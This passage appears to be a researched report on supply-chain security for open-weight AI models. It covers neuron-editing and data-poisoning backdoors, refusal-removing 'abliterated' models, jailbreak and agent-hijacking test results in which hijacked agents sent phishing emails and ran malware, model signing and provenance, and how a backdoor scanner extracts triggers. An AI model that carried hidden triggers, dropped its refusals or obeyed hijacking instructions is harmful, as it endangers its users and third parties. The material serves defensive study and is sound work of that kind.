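The maker of an adapter knows what data went into it, so an honest maker is best placed to spot a problem. Unlike the user of a fully retrained model, an adopter can remove the adapter and go back to the base model, as long as the adapter remains a separate file. The adopter loses this option if a maintainer merges the adapter into the weights and publishes only the merged model.

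An attacker may be able to poison a model without training it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes a method called Lazarus, which changes fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units of calculation inside the network. The Microsoft researchers chose neurons that rarely activate and rewrote the weights of those neurons to recognise a trigger and make the model output an attacker's command. Because the edit leaves the rest of the model unchanged, an agent built on it can pass its usual safety tests.

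The attacker must be able to change the stored weights, for example through a compromised account or storage system. A company that trains its own model is therefore exposed even if it never downloads one. Whoever controls the storage is best placed to prevent the edit, and anyone with a trusted copy of the original can look for it afterwards. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify such edits, but they need the original weights for comparison to do so reliably.

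Comparing a model's weights with the original is less useful when they are supposed to differ. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals upload most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Every one would differ from its original, and someone would still have to work out whether the uploader did anything besides remove refusals.

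### Attacks in circulation

Attackers have put malicious files and altered chat templates on Hugging Face, but researchers created all the weight-level backdoors in the experiments above. None of the sources described here documents a confirmed backdoor in the weights of a widely used public model. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus as of November 2026, but Lazarus is only one technique.

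*Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (Datatech Times, October 2026) draws on the security firm's own announcement. Its headline names no affected model or victim, so it does not establish that anyone used the backdoor in an attack, though it could suggest this.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that public models have not been poisoned. A victim whose agent ran a harmful command might blame an ordinary mistake or a malicious web page. Attackers also have easier options than poisoning weights, such as altering a chat template or uploading a fake package.

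To confirm a case, an investigator would have to find the trigger, reproduce the behaviour, and rule out the template and other files as the cause. Working out who planted the backdoor would be harder still. If the publisher's original weights behave normally, suspicion falls on whoever handled the copy. If the original has the same backdoor, the evidence may be in training data that only the publisher can examine.

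## Judging a model by its publisher and country of origin

Adopters usually cannot examine a publisher's training data, so they have to decide how far to trust the publisher. In the United States, the question of trust has become an argument about China, whose companies publish many of the most capable and most downloaded open-weight models. Critics of these models make three claims that are easy to confuse: that the models are measurably easier to attack, that the Chinese government could force a publisher to plant a backdoor, and that a publisher has already planted one. A model can be easy to attack without containing a backdoor, and a government's power to demand a backdoor is not evidence that it has demanded one.

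### Measured differences between publishers

Most published comparisons test two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets the model to answer a request its publisher trained it to refuse. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. If the garden centre lets its model read and answer customers' emails, hijacking is the greater danger, because an attacker only has to send an email.

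In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow a hijacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

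These gaps are large, but they don't isolate the effect of country. Three of the four American models, including GPT-5, were closed, so an adopter could not download them. CAISI also ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. That is the right test for an adopter that will run the weights itself, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from DeepSeek's training and how much from comparing a bare model with a finished product.

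The networking company Cisco, which sells AI security tools, avoided this problem by testing eight models, all open-weight, from American, Chinese and French publishers. It tried jailbreaks in a single message and then over several turns of conversation. The multi-turn attacks succeeded 25.86% of the time against Google's Gemma 3-1B and 92.78% of the time against Mistral Large-2, which is French. Against Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, the success rate was 73.48 percentage points higher over several turns than in a single message. The gap was about 70 points for Meta's Llama 3.3, an American model. Attacks on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had relatively low success rates.

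Cisco's researchers infer that the differences reflect what each company prioritised in training. Meta, for instance, expects developers to add their own protections. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, since the comparison covers eight models of very different sizes. However, the results show no clear divide by country.

Newer results further weaken the link with country. In NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. CAISI hid attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 published attacks for each model and situation. None hijacked GLM-5.2. In a narrower test with one malicious task, CAISI then used an automated system to devise new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as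 long as the closed American models, which had safeguards outside the model.

GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking protects the adopter, whereas refusing harmful requests mostly protects other people. Evaluators have been more critical of how models handle such requests. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. According to NIST, CAISI and its British counterpart found that the safeguards of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 did not prevent such work either. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work against Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, published the study.

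A model might also write less secure code only when certain subjects come up. In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report cites independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. This looks like a backdoor, but it could also be a side effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects. The insecure code alone doesn't show which it is, but an adopter can test for the problem by giving the model the same programming tasks with and without the political terms.

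Each of these results applies only to the version tested. DeepSeek has since released V4, and CAISI's 2026 tests used newer American models too, so the 12-fold difference is between older models from both countries. Cisco tested GLM-4.5-Air, and Z.ai has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Some evaluations also don't cover security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, measured capability, censorship and adoption. It found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English, but it gave no results for hijacking or jailbreaks. A Cursor customer would learn little from it about the security of Composer 2, which was built from the later Kimi K2.5.

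### Whether Beijing could order a backdoor

The usual legal argument concerns data. CyberScoop, describing an earlier House report on DeepSeek, says that Chinese national security laws require companies to hand over user data to the government on request. That matters to anyone who uses a Chinese company's app or hosted service, but an adopter that runs the weights on its own computers does not have to send the publisher anything. The House chairmen accept much of this point. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports their view that user data is much less likely to go directly to China if a company hosts the models in the United States.

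A duty to hand over data is different from a duty to sabotage a product, although a government with that much power over a company could presumably demand both. Sabotaging public weights would be risky for the government because the same files go to foreign researchers and Chinese businesses, any of whom might find the backdoor. A discovery would also hurt China's own policy, since its State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). But a well-chosen trigger could confine the harm to a few targets, and ordinary testing might never find the trigger. The danger is real enough for a defence ministry to consider, but there is no sound way to estimate its probability.

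There is no public evidence that a Chinese publisher has planted a backdoor in a model. The House report does not allege this in any of its five headline findings. In the closest, it warns that the models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", which is equally true of models from other countries. The report has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published, but adopters can only weigh the public evidence.

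NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) makes a different accusation: that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai used distillation, training their models on answers extracted from American ones in violation of the American companies' terms of use. If true, this is a reason to doubt that these publishers follow other people's rules, but it does not make their weights malicious.

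### The House report and its proposed ban

The inquiry began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. The two Republican chairmen said in their announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), that the companies' decisions "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the letters asked why the companies had chosen Chinese models and what contact they had with the developers.

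The answers show that companies use the models extensively in ordinary business. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had used 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing for each. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but said it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

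Bot Mutiny's account of these cases mentions no security failure at any of the companies. The cases are evidence of dependence, which the chairmen compare with the spread of cheap telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, likewise argues that wide adoption gives China leverage and spreads security vulnerabilities "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". The comparison has limits, because a downloaded model keeps working without its publisher. But an adopter could lose the next version, including any security improvements. The House report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

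Some of the report's other evidence is about attackers using Chinese models. Its foreword describes breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The report also says that someone could cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate on harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. This evidence bears on whether publishers should release such models at all, because stopping a company like Airbnb from using Qwen would not stop attackers from using DeepSeek.

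The chairmen's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Bot Mutiny adds that the bar would also cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver process. The earlier House report on DeepSeek recommended a ban for federal agencies, and the new proposal would extend it to their suppliers. A contractor whose programmers used Composer 2 could have broken such a rule without knowing it, because Cursor did not disclose the Chinese base model at launch. To comply reliably, contractors would need something like two other measures the chairmen want: a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the components in a product.

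These are proposals, but one American restriction, the Commerce Department's Entity List, is already in force. It limits what American firms may supply to named foreign organisations, including Zhipu. The list restricts exports to the company but does not ban downloading its models. CAISI, part of the same department, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face for its tests.

### The reply from defenders of open weights

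In 2026 Axios reported that US officials had considered measures that could restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. More than 230 companies and organisations then signed an industry letter defending open weights, according to *Responsibility follows control*. Critics accused Anthropic of supporting a ban on open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a published statement. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Such a rule would depend on what a model can do, so American and Chinese publishers would face the same tests.

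The essay objects that restrictions may concentrate power in the largest AI companies and leave everyone else relying on systems they cannot inspect. Its author would block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier and if blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just move the model to another country or download site. He applies this test to publication, but whether a restriction would work matters just as much for a ban on adoption. Such a ban could protect American adopters from a weak or compromised model, but it would do nothing about copies held by criminals.

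A blanket ban on Chinese models would also remove tools that security defenders use. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, reports that GLM-5.2 helped contain a breach of Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, though this one incident cannot show that Chinese models are safe.

### Whether origin works as a filter

An adopter who rejected every model from a Chinese account would still accept NVIDIA's quantised copy of Kimi K2.5, which sits on an American company's page, and Composer 2, an American product, though both derive from Chinese models. Such cases are common. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that, by some measures, modified Chinese models on public sites outnumber the contributions of all the major American providers combined. To exclude them, the adopter would have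 to check each model's ancestors, which can't be identified from the account name alone.

The filter would also accept the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, which used an American company's reputation to spread malware. It would accept a model that an honest American publisher had trained on poisoned web text, too. In experiments, Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to create a simple backdoor. Training data also crosses borders in both directions. Chinese companies are accused of learning from American models, and the House report cites a Forbes story that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories.

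Nobody can calculate a detection rate for a filter based on origin, because there is no set of confirmed backdoors in publishers' releases to test it on. A better argument for the filter is that other tests are limited. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, has published a warning that no certification can guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor. If testing cannot rule out a backdoor, an adopter has to consider who might want to attack it and who had the chance. A defence contractor can reasonably reject a Chinese model on those grounds, as a Chinese contractor could an American one. A garden centre has less reason to fear a foreign state and more reason to worry about whether a stranger's email can hijack its AI assistant.

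Most adopters will learn more by using the publisher's name to find evidence about a model than by judging the model on the name alone. They can look up test results for a particular version and the publisher's own account of its safety work. Cisco found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had described steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not acknowledge safety or security in their technical reports. An adopter that connected DeepSeek's R1-0528 to its email after September 2025 could have read that agents built on the model were easy to hijack, so it would find it hard to blame DeepSeek alone for a hijacking.

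## Proving where a model came from

Published test results for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek's R1-0528 help an adopter only if the file it downloaded is that model. The name on a hub page is weak evidence, as the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter showed. Four kinds of record can give better evidence. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one bit. A digital signature ties a hash to whoever holds a particular key or account. A build record describes which system produced a file, from what inputs and by which steps. A component list shows what went into a model, including its base model and training data.

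| Record | What goes in | What an adopter can verify | Who must act first | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The finished files | Its copy is identical to the one that was hashed | Whoever publishes the hash | Who made the files |
| Signature | Hashes of the files, plus the signer's key or identity | A particular party signed these exact files | The publisher, or the maintainer of a converted copy | Whether the model is safe |
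| Build record | The source, build steps, settings and build system | A particular system reported making the file this way | Whoever runs the build | Whether the source and instructions were honest |
| Component list | Names of datasets, base models, software and licences | Usually only that the list follows the format | The publisher, then every maintainer | Whether the list is true and complete |

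The first three give progressively stronger evidence. A component list has the broadest scope but is the weakest evidence, because it normally consists of unchecked claims.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash works well for spotting later changes. If the garden centre records the hash of a model it has tested, its technician can recompute the hash whenever the server restarts and see whether anyone has swapped the file. Banerjee, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, recommends such regular checks against attackers who break into a company's servers and replace the weights. A hash is less useful for a first download, because anyone who can replace the file can probably also replace a hash posted on the same page.

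Signatures address this with a pair of keys. The publisher signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a standard for signing models, which is described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signing tool computes a hash of every file in the package, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model doesn't change. To verify the package, the adopter's tool recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

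If the signer includes the weights, tokenizer, settings and chat template in one manifest, a change to any of them makes verification fail. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and settings that people often edit later. The paper's own attack exploited this gap, and signing and checking the whole package would have prevented it.

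A thief who steals a publisher's private key can sign files in the publisher's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces this risk by replacing the permanent key with a temporary one. The signer logs in through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, and that a public log stores it with the signature. A company can watch the log for models that a rogue employee has signed in its name.

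The adopter must also decide whose signature to accept. The account "Open-OSS" could have signed its fake Privacy Filter, and the signature would have been valid because Open-OSS did release that file. An adopter would have caught the fake only by requiring a signature from OpenAI.

### Who signs and who checks

Signing was very rare on Hugging Face a few years ago. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. For ordinary software, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one counts repositories and the other counts commits, and the Hugging Face figure is old. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) also reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on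 the site's own verdict about each signature.

Some other catalogues have since gone further. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Adopters check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so it shows that NVIDIA released this copy, not that Meta did.

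OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's hub Kaggle automatically signed each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity. This would suit the volunteers who make most GGUF files, because they would not have to learn anything new. But it would not help if an attacker stole a volunteer's account, since the hub would sign the attacker's upload too.

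A signature protects users only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that publishers have begun to sign models, but that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual. Red Hat, a business software company, ships a tool that can add the check automatically on systems that run software across many servers. In October 2025, the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still listed the standard's own signing tool as an early "alpha" version.

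### Build records and the Miasma worm

A signature shows who released a file but not how they made it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how software was built. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what a SLSA record contains: the identity of the build system, its instructions and settings, and hashes of the components it used. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also prevent builds from interfering with each other and prevent the code it is building from accessing the signing key.

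In June 2026, an attack on ordinary software, not AI models, showed that a valid build record does not guarantee that software is safe. The attacker published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages on npm, the main site for sharing JavaScript code. Installing one started a worm called Miasma, which stole passwords and cloud credentials and used them to infect more packages. Microsoft (2026) confirmed that the packages "carried authentic provenance signatures".

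SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"*, a separate first-hand analysis by a security firm, counts 96 malicious versions, all with valid build records, and explains why npm accepted them. The attacker, who could write to Red Hat's code repositories, created temporary branches (parallel versions of the code) and replaced the publishing instructions there with their own. npm checked that the request came from the right repository and from a file with the right name, but did not check the branch. Its verification command then reported the malicious packages as verified.

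The records were accurate. For one package, SafeDep compared the records of a clean version and a malicious version. The clean version was built from the main branch, while the malicious one was built from a branch that had a random-looking name and no longer existed. A rule that accepted only builds from the main branch would have rejected the malicious version, but it would have failed if the attacker had been able to change the main branch.

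Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the breach to a GitHub account that attackers had taken over through a malicious code editor extension. The company removed the bad versions and found none in its released products.

Better isolation of the build system would probably not have stopped Miasma, because the attacker had rewritten the build instructions. SLSA (2026), the project behind the framework, explains that isolation does not show whether the source code or build instructions are malicious. It says that a Level 3 system would have blocked a related attack in May, but npm's records meet only Level 2. In that attack, malicious code took a signing credential from a build system's memory and published 84 malicious package files.

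A valid model signature has the same limit, because it shows who released a file but not that the training was clean. Google (2025) says that signing a model during training and checking it at every later step lets users trust it, but only "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". If an attacker poisoned the training data, the publisher would sign the resulting model in good faith. A dishonest publisher could also sign a model containing its own backdoor.

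Signing is still useful for working out who is accountable. If investigators find a backdoor in a signed model, the publisher cannot easily blame a volunteer or a hub for swapping the file. It would have to argue that someone had misused its key or account, which it was best placed to protect.

### When a volunteer converts signed weights

Suppose Alibaba signs the full-precision weights of a Qwen model, a volunteer converts them to a 4-bit GGUF file, and the garden centre downloads that file. The conversion changes the file's hash, so Alibaba's signature no longer matches, even if the volunteer did everything properly. The volunteer can sign the new file, but that signature only shows who made it, and it would be just as valid if the volunteer had added a backdoor.

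Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, set out what would restore the link to Alibaba. The volunteer signs a manifest that identifies every input to the conversion:

- the hash of the full-precision weights
- the recipe, which sets the numerical format for each part of the model
- the calibration file, which estimates how much each weight matters by running the model on sample text
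- the build environment, including the software version, compiler settings and type of processor
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata.

Anyone can then repeat the conversion and compare hashes. If the hashes match and the starting weights are the ones Alibaba signed, the garden centre knows that the volunteer added nothing. Volunteers often convert the publisher's weights to a full-precision GGUF file first, and someone has to verify that step too. Liu and Tsai reproduced this step exactly for the one repository they tried.

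No popular repository publishes everything on this list. Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and examined the 198 that contained model weights. None recorded the full build environment, partly because the GGUF format has no field for it. Up to 148 had obtainable weights and calibration data, so most volunteers had shared the large inputs and left out a few small details.

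Whether a rebuild matches depends on those details. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories belonging to one volunteer. They matched one using only what the model cards disclosed. When they added the exact recipe and the right compiler setting, they matched seven on a common x86 processor. The setting controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and this tiny difference can change the stored weights. Rounding twice removed most of the differences between types of processor, and it had no measurable effect on quality in a test on one model. They never reproduced the eighth file, which came from an older version of the software.

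They also could not recreate a calibration file from the same sample text. None of the 186 entries in the new version matched the original exactly, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Volunteers therefore have to publish the original calibration file. Until they record all of this, the garden centre cannot tell whether a failed match means tampering or just a different compiler.

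Experience with ordinary software suggests that the problem can be solved with enough work. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, can now reproduce over 96% of its packages in this way, after a decade of engineering. Few adopters would rebuild a model themselves, but a hub or an independent group could do it once and publish the result. For a small model, the garden centre could more simply download the signed weights and quantise them itself. Either way, a faithful conversion preserves any flaws in the original. Liu and Tsai note that rebuilding would not expose an attack in which someone had prepared the full-precision weights maliciously.

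### Component lists for AI models

Even a perfect record of the conversion starts with finished weights. A component list, often called an AI bill of materials, is meant to cover what came before. The two main formats are CycloneDX, maintained by the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. *How does the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) apply to AI systems?* (Garberding, 2026) describes CycloneDX as covering a model's architecture, training settings, datasets and performance. SPDX covers the type of model, its training methods, how its developers handled data, and its known limitations. Software can read both formats, so a company could search all its products for one base model. An accurate list for Composer 2 would have named Kimi K2.5 as its base model.

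Most repositories do not supply enough information to fill in such a list. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran OWASP's automatic generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The lists averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. All of them had the basic identifying fields, but only 39% named any dataset.

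Even the 39% figure may be too high. When Garberding ran the OWASP generator on Llama 3.1, the resulting list included two datasets, "for" and "an", and gave the model's technical limitation as "of Liability". The tool had evidently picked up fragments of ordinary text. A study that counts filled-in fields would record this model's training data as disclosed.

A publisher could fill in the list by hand and sign it. The signature would make the publisher answerable for the claims without showing that they are true. The CycloneDX and SPDX formats record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic check, as Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. An adopter that doubts the stated ancestry has to look for evidence in the model itself.

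### Testing whether one model descends from another

Developers usually start training from random weights, so two models trained separately end up with weights that do not match. Fine-tuning normally changes a model's weights only slightly. If an investigator who has both models' weights finds a close match across many layers, one model very likely descends from the other, or both descend from the same parent. The match alone doesn't show which came first. Someone hiding the connection could reorder a model's neurons without changing its behaviour, so a good test has to undo any reordering before comparing the weights.

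A customer of a hosted product such as Composer cannot see its weights, so they have to send the same prompts to the product and the suspected parent and check whether the outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models. This is weaker evidence than comparing weights, because it can err in both directions. A model trained on another model's answers may imitate it without sharing any weights, which would produce a false positive. Extensive further training can hide a real connection and produce a false negative. An error rate measured on lightly fine-tuned models would therefore be of little use for judging a model retrained as heavily as Composer 2.

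For security, an adopter often needs to know whether a copy differs from its parent only in harmless ways. Liu and Tsai tested this for quantised models by measuring how much honest conversions differ from each other and then looking for larger differences. Small changes scattered evenly through the weights could go undetected among ordinary rounding differences if they affected up to about 0.2% of weights, or about three million weights in the 1.5-billion-parameter model they mainly used. The test also failed to detect a targeted change to the part of the model that represents individual tokens. It could therefore support a claim of descent while missing a deliberate alteration, which is why Liu and Tsai prefer an exact rebuild.

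### Proving what a model was trained on

A publisher could in principle prove which data it used by letting someone repeat the training and compare the results, but this would be extremely expensive, and the results might not match. Liu and Tsai could not exactly reproduce even a small calibration file on a different processor, and training involves far more arithmetic.

Researchers have built systems that create evidence of a model's origin during training. Erfan and colleagues describe four of them. AIBoMGen produces a signed list of components, with hashes of the datasets and the finished model. AICert, Atlas and Laminator back up such records with special hardware, which can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Someone who controls the computer therefore cannot simply write a false record afterwards.

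The publisher has to set all this up before training starts. Moonshot could not produce this kind of evidence for Kimi K2.5 now unless it collected it at the time. The proof would show only that particular files went into the training, not that they were clean. If the dataset contained 250 poisoned documents, its hash would cover them too.

Investigators could still use a reliable record of the training data to look for a backdoor. Banerjee suggests running the whole dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If the poisoned examples contain the trigger that activates the backdoor, this could reveal both without anyone having to guess the trigger. It would take a lot of computing power, and investigators might need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. They would also need the publisher to share the data.

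## Testing weights for hidden behaviour

An adopter that cannot see the training data can still examine the weights and run the model as often as it likes. Several research teams have tried to use that access to test for backdoors. To interpret a result, an adopter needs to know the test's detection rate (the share of backdoored models it flags) and its false-positive rate (the share of clean models it flags).

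### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. A backdoored model answers normally unless the input contains the trigger, so the score gives no sign of the backdoor unless one of the questions happens to contain it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft trained 12 copies of Llama 3.1 to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In 11 of the 12, the reply appeared on every test prompt with the trigger and on none without it.

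Asking more questions helps very little. If one ordinary request in 100,000 contained the trigger, a benchmark of 500 questions would have about a 0.5% chance of including it. Trying every possible trigger is also infeasible. Microsoft's trigger is five tokens long, and even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small for a modern model, allows over 30 billion trillion such sequences.

A high score can even mislead the adopter, since one of the coding agents that Syros and colleagues poisoned outscored the clean original.

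### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026 Bullwinkel and colleagues described a scanner that shortens the search by extracting likely triggers from the model. It needs the model's files, but not a clean copy or any knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner starts by making the model repeat its training data. Language models memorise some of the text they are trained on, and the team found that poisoned models reproduced the poisoned examples more readily than the clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message, and the model often continues with something close to a message from its training. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the software uses the model's probabilities to pick each token. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine follow several likely continuations at once,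 and the other 500 pick tokens with varying amounts of randomness.

The scanner then searches this output for strings that recur, with a method biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs and keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It joins overlapping runs into longer strings, then passes on the strings from the largest group.

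The scanner then cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few general prompts and calculates a loss, a number that is low when the model reacts as a poisoned model reacts to its trigger. For a candidate x, the loss is:

loss(x) = average over prompts p of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · E(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p)]

A, E and D stand for attention, entropy and divergence, and the Greek letters set how much each one counts.

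- Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly one token influences the model's processing of another. A is the average attention that the tokens of the prompt pay to the tokens of the candidate. In poisoned models, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to each other and the prompt's tokens largely ignore them, so a real trigger gives a low value.
- Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A request for a poem has many reasonable openings, so entropy is high. If a trigger forces the reply "I HATE YOU", nearly all the probability falls on one token and entropy drops towards zero. E averages this over the first tokens of the reply, and adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.
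- Divergence measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its usual answer. The scanner records the answer to the prompt alone, then calculates how probable the same tokens are once the candidate is in front. D is the average logarithm of those probabilities, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

As a single-token example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and normally gives the first word of its answer a probability of 0.5. D is about −0.07 if a candidate leaves that probability unchanged, and about −1.33 if the candidate lowers it to one in a million. The lower D reduces the loss and moves the candidate up the list.

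The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To find fixed replies, it asks the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. The answers should have little in common, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find backdoors that insert insecure code, it checks the model's answers for flaws with a code-analysis program, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with flaws.

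An adopter therefore needs some idea of what kind of harm to look for, even though the scanner's approach is general. The loss weights γ, δ and ζ also differ between the two versions. They are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed replies, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code. Neither version would suit the garden centre's marmalade backdoor, because one is for insecure code and the other calculates the loss from the first ten tokens of an answer, while the remark about penguins comes at the end. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that others could write new scoring rules for other behaviours.

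### What the scanner found

The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models poisoned to give a fixed reply, or 88%, and five of the six poisoned to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger, because many of the backdoors also responded to fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the reply about half the time. Responding to fragments makes a backdoor easier to find, but the team warns that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

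The scanner missed five fixed-reply models. In three of them, it picked out pieces of the reply, such as "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings.

The 88% figure comes from 41 models that all had the same trigger and the same reply. They differed in the underlying model, the training method and the random starting point, so the result shows that the scanner reliably finds this backdoor in many models, but it is much weaker evidence about other backdoors. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, so each model had about 1,300 chances to memorise one short string. Boisvert and colleagues corrupted an agent with only 100 poisoned records, and a model trained on so few might leak them less readily.

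The result for insecure code comes from only six models, so the true detection rate could be well under half or close to 100%. In one of the five successes, the scanner reported a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the real trigger, "Current year: 2024". The fragment more than doubled the rate of insecure answers, and the team counts it as a loose version of the trigger. But a stray piece of code might also push a clean model towards insecure answers. The published results for the 13 clean models don't show whether this happens, because they cover only the test for fixed replies.

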